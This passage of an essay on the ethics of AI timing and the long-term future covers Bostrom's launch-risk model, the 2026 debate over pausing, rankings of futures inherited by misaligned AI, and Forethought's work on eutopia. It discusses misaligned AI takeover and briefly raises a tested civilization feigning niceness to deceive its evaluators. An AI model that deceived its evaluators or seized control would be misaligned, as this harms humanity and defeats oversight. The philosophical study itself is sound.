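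Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but habryka also complained that the paper often states its conclusions without saying that they depend on the person-affecting view. The abstract does mention that view before it says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The comparison with surgery is made without that condition, although an AI catastrophe, unlike a patient's death in surgery, would also prevent future generations from being born.

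One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who care a little about future generations and would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Every wait in the basic model grew by at least four years, so launching immediately was no longer best in any case. This may be the most damaging of the replies, because it reaches that result while keeping nearly all of Bostrom's assumptions.

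The same commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also mean the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model only calculates when life expectancy goes up, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. But the paper's tables list these limits under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

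Other commenters questioned the list of outcomes. The model has no future like Prison, which would be worse than death, and including one would lower the risk worth taking. It also gives no probability that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does consider a sharp fall in death rates before the launch, and finds that it would justify a longer wait, especially for people who discount the future only slightly. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait, but noted that it has been slow so far.

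### The dispute over pace in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for a slowdown to gain "an extra year or two". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the companies coordinate their pace, and seeking cooperation between countries.

Using extra time to make AI safer makes sense on either calculation. For the whole future, a two-year delay needs to raise the chance of success by only about two billionths of its level, if we leave other dangers aside. For people alive now, it needs to raise that chance by about 1.5% of its level at the actual death rate, or 5% at the rate in Bostrom's model. If the risk of failure is 20%, that means reducing it to 18.8% or 16%. Bostrom favours a pause of about this length, provided that it comes at the end.

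Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models for safety reasons (ETV Bharat, "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns," September 2026). His claim is about how much safety a coordinated delay would add, and people could disagree about that whichever calculation they use.

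Amodei had earlier drawn criticism from the opposite side. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accused both Bostrom, in his timing paper, and Amodei, in an earlier paper, of arguing for faster AI development, a position he called abhorrent. One of his reasons is personal. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. This concern about people alive now leads him to caution, although in Bostrom's model older people have more reason than the young to hurry.

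The two calculations give different answers for long delays. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a treaty with no end date against building superintelligence. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, a 50-year ban would sacrifice almost none of the future's possible value, but most people alive today would die before it ended. For existing people, such a ban makes sense only if the risk is about as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% of its level each year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is 35.5 years. If safety research makes no progress and the risk stays at 99%, it is best never to launch.

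## Who or what inherits the future: aligned AI, humans, aliens or misaligned AI

In his timing model, Bostrom counts a failed superintelligence as a total loss. That is right for the people it kills, but the AI would still have the galaxies and would use them for something. If the result were worth having, failure would be a smaller loss than the model implies. A permanent ban on superintelligence has a drawback too, because people would have to manage the whole future with human minds.

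*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), an essay by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, compares these outcomes. The opinions and numbers come from Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expanded his draft and devised many of its categories.

### Seven classes and four heirs

The essay sorts futures by what happens to the part of the universe that humanity could reach.

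- Strong Utopia: the future achieves at least 95% of its potential value.
- Weak Utopia: it falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with "glorious merely-human civilizations", where people lead fuller lives and far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
- Pretty Good: it is worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
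- Conscious Meh: it is worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, and it contains a lot of conscious experience.
- Unconscious Meh: it lies in the same range but contains little or no experience. One example is a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles.
- Weak Dystopia: it is worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as the last class.
- Strong Dystopia: it is about as bad as physics allows.

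Four heirs might bring about these futures. The first is humanity with an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues what people would ideally want. The second is humanity without superintelligence. The third is a random alien species that arrives tomorrow with a superintelligence aligned to its own goals. The fourth is a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers would want on reflection.

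Soares gave each heir a probability of ending in each class of future. He called the figures "ass numbers", off-the-cuff guesses that more thought might change. Humanity with an aligned superintelligence gets the best futures almost by definition, as one reader complained. Bensinger replied that he expected little disagreement about that heir, and that the main disagreement would be over how bad a misaligned AI's future would be.

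Soares started by estimating the chance that humans without superintelligence would keep the universe, which he put at 20%. He gave a 50% chance that they would lose it to aliens and a 30% chance that they would lose it to a misaligned AI that aliens had built. The table converts his odds into percentages.

| Class | Humans who keep control | Humans without superintelligence, overall |
|---|---|---|
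| Strong Utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

For misaligned AI, Soares expects a wasteland of squiggles by default, which is Unconscious Meh. If we treat that outcome as nearly certain, the table implies that he gives a future inherited by aliens about a 40% chance of being Pretty Good, about a 50% chance of falling into one of the two Meh classes, and only a few percent chance of being one of the utopias. He gives Strong Dystopia less than a 0.5% chance regardless of who or what inherits the future.

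### Why Soares ranks the heirs in this order

Soares ranks humanity with an aligned superintelligence far above humanity without one. He thinks that working out what the future should look like is a subtle problem, and that minds with fewer than ten slots of working memory would solve much less of it. The superintelligence might set up some guardrails and leave most choices to people.

He is still fairly optimistic about unassisted humans, provided that nobody overruns them and dissatisfied groups can always leave and start again elsewhere. He thinks they could, over a very long time, do much of what a superintelligence would have done. Without the freedom to leave, they could get stuck in a bad society forever.

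Soares ranks aliens third because he judges futures by what he calls cosmopolitan values, which include concern for strange minds as well as human ones. He thinks these values are complicated and that a random species is unlikely to share them. He would be delighted to meet aliens, even ant-people who wanted to lay eggs in our corpses and refrained only because we were well defended, but he would still care whether a galaxy went to them or to us.

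He also suspects that many advanced aliens have no conscious experience. If his picture of consciousness is broadly right, he puts the odds that many such species are conscious, rather than few, at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3. To show that something can steer the future without experiencing anything, he imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe until it gets a chosen result. It would be extremely powerful and would not think at all. The example shows that power without consciousness is possible in principle, but nobody can build such a machine, so it is little evidence of how common this is among creatures that have to plan.

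Misaligned AI ranks last, below aliens, because aliens would have evolved, as humans did. Evolution gave humans concern for others partly because our ancestors lived in groups and could not calculate the exact benefit of each kind act. Soares expects some aliens to have a similar history, whereas companies train AIs to be capable as quickly as possible. He is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of hundreds of unrelated superintelligences would be conscious.

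This last step is less certain than the others. Aliens who share some of our concerns might be more likely to produce both things we love and things we hate, and Soares admits that his guess in their favour could easily be wrong.

### An order without distances

Even the order of the classes is incomplete, because Conscious Meh and Unconscious Meh cover the same range of value. A future in either class could be better than one in the other.

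The larger problem is that only two boundaries have numbers. Strong Utopia starts at 95% of potential value, and the dystopias start below an empty universe, which we can put at 0. Examples define the boundaries in between, and people will value those examples differently. Ruth, who rated Village highly, might put Weak Utopia at 0.9 and Pretty Good at 0.5. Someone stricter than Owen might put them at 0.1 and 0.001. Suppose both put Strong Utopia at 1, the two Meh classes at 0 and Weak Dystopia at −0.1, and set Strong Dystopia aside.

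With Soares's probabilities, the future of humans without superintelligence is then worth about 0.27 to Ruth and 0.04 to the stricter person. Suppose the alternative is to build a superintelligence that will bring Strong Utopia if it is aligned and Unconscious Meh if it is not. Ruth should prefer to build it only if the chance of alignment is above about 27%, while the stricter person needs a chance of only about 4%. If the chance is 15%, the stricter person should choose to build it and Ruth should not, although they agree about the order of the classes and about every probability. Soares's view is closer to the stricter person's, since he guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse.

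The same problem appears in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)*. One commenter thought that a superintelligence aligned with normal human values would be "a big win". Someone replied that, on the post's definitions, this outcome "hardly contributes" to expected value compared with utopia. The two could agree about what would happen and disagree only about how much worse than utopia it would be.

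The ranking of who inherits the future also depends on how much better some outcomes are than others. Let H be the value of a future in which unassisted humans keep control, and A the value of one run by aliens. If misaligned AI is worth nothing, humans without superintelligence are worth 0.2H + 0.5A overall, so they rank above aliens only if H is more than 2.5 times A. Soares thinks the ratio is much larger than that. On Ruth's values, humans rank narrowly above aliens, but if she raised the value of Pretty Good from 0.5 to 0.8, aliens would rank slightly higher.

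Rare outcomes can also matter. A 0.4% chance of Strong Dystopia lowers the expected value by 0.004 if that class is valued at −1, but by 0.4 if it is valued at −100. We can't tell from the definition, "about as bad as physically possible", which value is closer.

### Why one missing ingredient might ruin everything

Misaligned AI ranks low partly because of Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that losing just one of several parts of human value could make the future nearly worthless. If value were a sum of ten equal parts, losing one would reduce the total by a tenth. Yudkowsky thinks value behaves more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

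One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it indefinitely. Another example is consciousness. A civilization without it could make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was possible. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thought that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value, and that aliens who had evolved all three might be our friends.

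Ranking misaligned AI low also requires a second claim, that such an AI would probably lack at least one of these ingredients. Some readers doubt that it would lack boredom. A machine that keeps repeating itself will not make scientific discoveries or build spaceships, so almost any capable machine will need a tendency to try new things. That is a good reason to expect exploration, but a machine that explores only to achieve a goal can stop once it has found the best way to do so. Yudkowsky's kind of boredom has to apply to the goal as well, whereas a machine that mines gold would try many ways to mine and never tire of gold.

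The argument that small differences in values are fatal may also apply between people, who differ in how much they care about novelty, sympathy and many other things. One person's ideal future might then be nearly worthless to another. Bensinger disagrees, predicting that working out what he would want if he knew more and thought more clearly would give the same final answers as doing it for all of humanity. He thinks his selfish wishes would be satisfied almost at once, leaving nearly the whole universe for everyone else. That is possible, but nobody has tested it, and anyone who shares his optimism about humans needs to explain why it applies only to them. Soares points to humans' shared evolutionary history, which an AI would lack.

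If one missing ingredient can destroy the value of a future, restoring it might require few resources. A comment under *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* describes a hypothetical trade with minds that care only about molecular squiggles. We would build our computers in the shape they like, and they would run their calculations in a way that produces joyful conscious life. Each side would give up almost nothing, and their part of the universe would become valuable to us. But the trade requires someone who cares about conscious life and still has something to offer. A misaligned AI that had already taken everything from humanity would have no reason to agree to it, unless it later met aliens who cared about conscious life.

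### Whether satisfied goals are enough

An AI that filled the universe with squiggles would have achieved its goal. Some people, such as Dalrymple (2012), would welcome an advanced machine civilization whether or not it shared our values. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple argument against counting every satisfied goal as valuable. Hardly anyone would care which way an electrical switch pointed, even if its two positions were labelled "pleasure" and "pain". If satisfying a very simple goal has no value, it is hard to see why satisfying a paperclip maker's goal should have any just because the machine is cleverer.

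The poster concluded that experiences matter to the extent that they resemble human ones. A commenter replied that a species without humour or love would then see no value in ours, and would be mistaken. The poster accepted that such a species would disagree with us but denied that anyone could show it to be wrong. The commenter's example is still a good reason not to judge experiences by their resemblance to our own. We would want that species to give weight to experiences it had never had, so we should be willing to give some weight to those we have never had.

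### Christiano's case for some unaligned successors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a position between these two in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018). He thought that some unaligned AIs might use the universe well, but not that every AI with goals deserves it. He warned that sympathy could mislead people, and preferred to compare AIs to powerful corporations that care little about human beings rather than to our children.

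Christiano defines a "good successor" using a von Neumann–Morgenstern gamble. An AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor is worth more than 0.9. He guessed that unaligned AIs' own flourishing would recover about 25% of what we would lose, in expectation, by failing at alignment. He added that more thought might reduce this figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

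To show how people might get a good successor without solving alignment, he proposed simulating evolution on a computer until it produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. We would then test whether its members were "nice", and in particular whether they would hand their own world to a civilization they had simulated. If they passed, we would hand our world to them.

Civilizations might have a selfish reason to follow this rule. The members of a simulated civilization cannot be sure that their world is real, and if they refuse to share it, they may fail the test and get nothing. Those who agree give up one universe but may receive another, and they avoid the danger of building an AI they can't align. Little is lost in the exchange as long as the new owners use a universe about as well as the old ones would have.

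Christiano thinks the moral value of a civilization probably doesn't depend on very detailed facts about its history, but Yudkowsky disagrees. If value is as fragile as he says, the details matter a great deal, and a polite civilization could still do something worthless with the galaxies.

The test also has practical problems. A civilization that suspected it was being tested could pretend to be nice. If its members could feel pain, the simulation would also contain a whole evolutionary history of suffering, and running it might take enormous computing power.

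Soares rejects a cruder version of the idea, in which developers put many AIs together in a pen and reward those that multiply. He thinks these AIs would still kill us, because they would be built differently from animals and because the developers would set up the pen incorrectly. Christiano's simulation would copy evolution much more closely, but even if it worked, it would produce something like the aliens that Soares ranks well below humans.

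Christiano himself regards an unaligned successor as a fallback. People with an aligned AI could take their time and still hand the universe to someone else later, but they could not take control back from an unaligned AI.

### Would today's kind of AI leave anything of value?

Christiano wrote before companies had built chatbots from large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. *Varieties of Doom* (2025), an essay by John David Pressman, who has built AI agents, argues that these systems make a worthless future much less likely. He would regard killer robots as an atrocity, but if they had learned from human culture, kept learning and had humanlike motives, he would value their future at perhaps 70% of ours.

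His main evidence against Yudkowsky's view is that different AI models tend to develop similar internal representations of the world, even when their training differs. He accepts that this does not establish what goals they will have. Two AIs can share an accurate picture of the universe and pursue completely different goals.

Pressman therefore estimates the probability of each of Yudkowsky's ingredients. He gives an 80% chance that AI successors would be conscious and a 90% chance that there would be more than one mind, so they would have someone to care about. He is 99% confident that they would care about each other if they wanted to have fun. He breaks the wish for fun into getting bored (90%), continuing to learn (90%) and not wireheading (80%). Wireheading means seizing direct control of one's own reward signal instead of doing anything worthwhile. Multiplying the six figures gives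 46%, which he lowers to about one third because the list is incomplete. He gives only a 50% chance that AI successors would have a sense of free will, but leaves this out of the calculation because he doesn't think a valuable future needs it.

Pressman then multiplies the chances that each ingredient is missing and gets about 4 in 10 million for a classic paperclip maker, though he says his numbers should be taken "seriously but not literally". This figure can't support his conclusion that the danger is negligible. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the failures are independent, and an AI with an alien design would probably lack several ingredients at once. The figure also covers only futures in which all six are missing. If Yudkowsky is right that losing one can be enough, the relevant figure could be as high as 54%, the chance that at least one is missing.

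Pressman and Soares disagree most about whether AI successors would be conscious. Pressman gives them an 80% chance of being conscious, while Soares expects almost none of them to be. This is partly because Soares was thinking of AIs that have little in common with humans. Pressman points out that language models can answer questions about their earlier intentions and often describe having experiences. But a model trained on human writing would probably describe experiences whether or not it had any. Pressman also expects an AI to be less conscious the more it relies on searching through possible plans, as chess programs do, and a superintelligence might rely heavily on this kind of search.

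A one-third chance of a future worth 0.7, and a two-thirds chance of one worth nothing, is worth about 0.23, close to Christiano's guess of 0.25. On either figure, replacing a misaligned AI with an aligned one would gain about three quarters of the value at stake. Their arguments imply that failure would be less bad than Soares thinks, but most of the case for alignment remains.

Pressman uses his 70% figure to argue against a long pause. He imagines two buttons. The first stands for a 30-year pause and carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that ends industrial civilization for good. The second stands for going ahead and carries a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone and then settle the universe. If we count the lasting collapse as worth almost nothing, and everything else goes perfectly, the values are:

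- Pause: 0.85
- Go ahead: 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.97

Pressman says he would choose the pause if the AI were a paperclip maker. But going ahead would then be worth 0.9, still more than the pause's 0.85, because he has assumed that AI is less dangerous than the pause. The worth of the successors makes no difference to the choice.

If AI were more dangerous, the choice between going ahead and pausing could depend on how good the AIs' future would be. With a 30% chance that the AIs kill everyone, going ahead is worth 0.91 if their future is worth 0.7, which makes it better than pausing. If their future is worth 0.23, going ahead is worth only 0.77, and pausing is better. The two options are equally good when the AIs' future is worth 0.5.

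## Forethought's scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Soares used seven classes of future, but Bostrom has long recommended a rule that needs only two. In a 2013 paper he advised anyone pursuing the impartial good to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule, which he calls maxipok, treats all OK outcomes alike. If Village counts as OK, an AI with a 91% chance of bringing about Village ranks above one with a 90% chance of bringing about Expansion, however much better Expansion would be.

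Bostrom offered this only as a rule of thumb. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Guive Assadi quote this remark in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) and describe a case where the rule goes wrong. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with bioweapons, and a strong world government would reduce the risk from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later date. If the future without that government is worth 1, the expected values are:

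- No world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- World government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Maxipok favours the world government, although it is the worse option unless the risk it removes is above 5%.

### The cost of a mediocre future

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) instead gives each future its own number, on the same scale as *No Easy Eutopia*, from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1. The expected value of the future is then Surviving (S) multiplied by Flourishing (F). S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss.

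To illustrate, MacAskill supposes that S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to what he believes.

- As things stand: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- Certain survival, same quality: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02
- Same risk, best quality: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72

Surviving into a mediocre future therefore loses 36 times as much as the risk of not surviving. Removing that risk entirely would be worth no more than raising F from 10% to 12.5%. In general, the ratio between the two possible gains is

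S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

The argument depends on flourishing being low. At 99% survival and 1% flourishing, the ratio is 9,801. At 80% survival and 90% flourishing, it falls to 0.44, so there is more than twice as much to gain from survival as from flourishing.

The ratio compares how much room for improvement there is in survival and flourishing, not how much anyone could achieve. MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably harder to improve, which he considers the strongest argument against his approach. He therefore claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark" of priority.

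On MacAskill's figures, an AI that would raise the quality of the future from 0.1 to 0.2 has the higher expected value even if it cuts the chance of survival from 80% to 41%, because 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.082, while 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. He does not recommend gambles like this. He says that people also have obligations to those alive now, and that he is not arguing for abandoning common sense and doing harm on the basis of abstract arguments. Still, this uncomfortable result is a good reason to ask whether F is really as low as 0.1.

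### Common-sense utopia

In *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill define a mostly-great future as one worth more than 0.5 and a "eutopia" as one worth more than 0.9. They ask how likely a mostly-great future would be if people tried no harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about.

Forethought's test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy, on Earth or beyond it if they choose. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. The scenario resembles Village, but has ten times the population and lets people leave.

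Suppose the alternative to this world is a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. In their forum summary, MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, admit that intuition strongly favours the common-sense utopia. ("Finm" is Moorhouse's username.) By the gamble method, that intuition makes it worth more than 0.1. They think the intuition is mistaken, because a single flaw could cost such a world most of its value without anyone in it noticing. Possible flaws include:

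- Size: if more good lives make a better world, a civilization that fills the galaxy could be billions of times better than one around the Sun. The people already alive might gain nothing from expanding and see no reason to do it.
- Digital minds: if people own them like software, their lives might be far worse than they could have been. If they get the vote and soon outnumber humans, they will control society, which is a disaster if human values have special importance.
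- Wellbeing: a future of "happiness machines" in constant bliss loses nearly everything if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. If only experience matters, a future of rich and varied human lives wastes resources that could have supported the machines.
- Time: people who care 2% less about each successive year would accept a benefit next year in exchange for a loss half as large in every year from two centuries on, for a million years. (The essay starts the losses after 150 years, which at 2% is slightly too early for the trade to appeal to them.)

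A society might also ban the most valuable goods, fill space with nearly identical lives, or lock in its values before it has thought about them. Most of these questions have no answer that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

History gives the argument some support. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. Today farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery each year. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the modern world is deeply flawed by religious, conservative, environmentalist and socialist standards, though for different reasons. This is good evidence that large moral errors are common and hard for the people making them to see. It is weaker evidence that one error would destroy most of a future's value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill claim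 only that, by these standards, modern society has lost a "significant fraction" of its potential.

### Multiplying five factors

*No Easy Eutopia* presents a toy model of Yudkowsky's idea that value behaves like a product. Every future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of five factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. The scores are independent and uniformly distributed, and the value of the future is their product.

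The average score is 0.5, so the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. The future at the 99.9th percentile, which the model treats as the best feasible one, is worth 0.48. To find the share of futures worth more than some value x, let L = −ln x. The share is

1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24).

Half of the top value is 0.24, where L is about 1.43 and the share is about 1.5%. A future that scored 0.75 on all five factors would fall just short of that half.

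Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few futures come close in value to the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if many do. They suggest that a view is fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future is below 1%. The model doesn't quite meet that standard, but it does if the best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, where the essay puts it elsewhere. That future is worth 0.64 in the model, and only about 0.6% of futures are worth more than half of that.

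Someone who doubts that value is fragile could fairly object that the model assumes it is. The table shows the results of combining the same five scores differently.

| How the scores combine | Average value | 99.9th percentile | Share above half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, all five always equal | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

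Most of the result comes from multiplying. The essay defends this by comparing the future to a life that is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression, which may make it closer to an average life than to the best ones. Pain and depression spoil a person's enjoyment of other things, but it is less clear that a lack of diversity would spoil the happiness of billions of people who never missed it.

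The expected value of the future also depends on whether the factors are independent. A civilization wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. In the comments on the forum summary, Moorhouse pointed out that correlation between the factors can greatly raise the expected value without raising any factor's average. In the table, perfect correlation raises it more than fivefold.

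Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, raised a different objection in the same comments. If value is the product of many factors, improving some of them will still leave most of the others wrong. Going from a ten-billionth of the best future's value to a billionth is a tenfold gain, but it is tiny compared with protecting a future that was already on course to be the best. Shulman would put the effort into that kind of protection, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship in a world that would otherwise get things right.

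MacAskill replied that he agreed with Shulman if there are 100 factors, but not necessarily if there are five. People could also help in worlds where only one factor is still wrong, or improve all the factors together. In the toy model, perfecting one of five factors raises the expected value from 0.03 to 0.06. With 100 factors, it would also double the expected value, but the starting value has 30 zeros after the decimal point. So MacAskill's argument works only if value is fragile enough to depend on several factors, but not on a very large number of them.

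### Why linear views are fussy

*No Easy Eutopia* also makes a more systematic argument, based on how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources available. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce about twice the value, so a mostly-great future has to use most of the resources within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On this view, a perfect society limited to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

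It would also have to use those galaxies the right way. On a linear view, each region adds to the total value separately, so the best future repeats the most valuable arrangement of matter and energy as many times as possible. If few other arrangements are even half as good, a universe full of free and happy people could still miss most of the possible value.

As evidence that the best things are far better than the rest, the essay quotes Dostoevsky, who said that a person might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures. The essay treats this as a likely exaggeration, but it also cites a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

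Five months later, MacAskill and Assadi were agnostic about a stronger claim, that the best uses of resources are about a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses. They point out that sensations such as brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which is some evidence against such extreme differences in pleasure. They also warn against confusing possible uses with likely ones. Almost no way of arranging matter makes a working car, but a car factory reliably makes them. A footnote in *No Easy Eutopia* relies on the observation that most possible uses of resources are worthless, which is therefore weak evidence about the likely uses.

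Linear views can still be fussy if the gap is twofold rather than a thousandfold, but then we can infer much less about F from their fussiness. If people use all the galaxies, and nearly every likely use is 45% as good as the best one, mostly-great futures would be very rare, yet F would be about 0.45. With S at 80%, perfecting the future would then gain about five times as much as guaranteeing survival, instead of 36 times.

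### Why most views with an upper limit are fussy too

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd, and one way to avoid it is to put an upper limit on value. If the limit is low enough, common-sense utopia already achieves most of the possible value, and reaching a mostly-great future looks easy. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that reaching one is still hard on most views that limit value.

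If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the view is linear in practice. The universe probably contains a vast number of alien civilizations, so humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Doubling what humanity contributes would therefore very nearly double the value of that contribution.

To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. But such a view also has a strange consequence, because it can rank one option above a second even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

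How the view combines good things with bad ones also matters. Suppose one unit is what a single star system can hold, and n units of good are worth n/(n + 1), so one unit is worth half the limit of 1. Bad things count the same way, but negatively. The essay compares a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and none of bad.

- Scored separately, the larger future is worth 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 and the smaller one 5/6 = 0.83.
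- Scored jointly, the larger future has nine net units and is worth 9/10 = 0.90, while the smaller one is still worth 0.83.

Suppose a civilization fills all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach but uses one of them for bad things. If goods and bads are scored separately, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad subtracts 0.5, so the future is no longer mostly great. The same share of the world's wealth today, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, would be a few millionths of a cent. On this view, a future can easily have enough good to be mostly great, but it must also be almost completely free of bad.

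Joint scoring is easygoing, because a large amount of good can offset a lot of bad. Its first problem is that a tiny change in the future can greatly change the score. If a million galaxies of bad things exactly cancel the good things elsewhere, the future is worth 0, but adding a common-sense utopia around one star raises it to 0.5.

The other problem is that there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. A hell that filled every star system would then be over 10²² times as bad as the best future is good, so even a tiny chance of it would make extinction the better prospect.

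A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, doubted that the future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who could end such lives would do so. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten others. The argument also doesn't apply to Prison, where the AI keeps people alive.

In the comments on the forum summary, OscarD suggested avoiding the tipping problem by multiplying people's average wellbeing by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population grows, so that one extra galaxy changes almost nothing. MacAskill agreed that this works, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed something similar. But MacAskill thought, and OscarD accepted, that the view would still have to apply to the difference humanity makes and would probably still favour extinction.

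OscarD's doubts about separate scoring are harder to answer. He asked whether we should count moments, lives or galaxies. A civilization spread over 10²² star systems will contain an enormous number of toothaches, which may be enough to ruin it if we count moments, but it may contain no bad lives. Whether the view is fussy depends on which unit we count, and the view itself gives no basis for choosing one.

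Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a small share of the possible views are easygoing. But the number of versions a view has is a poor guide to its plausibility. The easygoing version fits most people's judgment about common-sense utopia better than its rivals do, and each rival also has consequences that are hard to accept.

### What a score near zero means

In one example, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a linear view. A hundred billion people live wonderful lives in that world, but its score is close to extinction's because the score measures only how far the world falls short of the best feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this discovery cut the score of every Earthbound future by the same factor,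 without making anyone's life in those futures worse.

The low score still implies that a 1-in-1,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is ten times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore need a reason to set aside people's firmest judgments about such gambles.

One reason they give is that people are bad at thinking about scale. Another is that people often believe their lives would be nearly perfect if they had some particular thing, then get it and want something else. A future that seems just within reach may look close to perfect for the same reason. That could be right, but perhaps the later dissatisfaction is the mistake, and the thing was as good as it had seemed.

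### Whether future people would find the target

Even if mostly-great futures are rare, people might reach one by aiming for it, just as engineers build aircraft even though very few arrangements of metal can fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether most people with power would come to understand what is good and care enough to pursue it.

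Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement may not survive once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. A life designed for maximum pleasure might look nothing like one designed for achievement. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more, much as two walkers who leave the same spot are close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

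Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. The history that led to today's values would look like progress to us whatever those values were. Many reforms also succeeded because the victims campaigned for them, but chickens can't campaign, and digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude wouldn't try to.

Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic, but people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now. Great wealth could make people more generous once their selfish wants were met. Yet billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival, also have no natural limit.

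Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may strike most people as alien. People who learned them might not care, and those who expected to care might prefer not to learn them. If there are no such truths, nothing leads people who start with different moral views to the same answer. Even two people who wanted only to maximize pleasure would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best.

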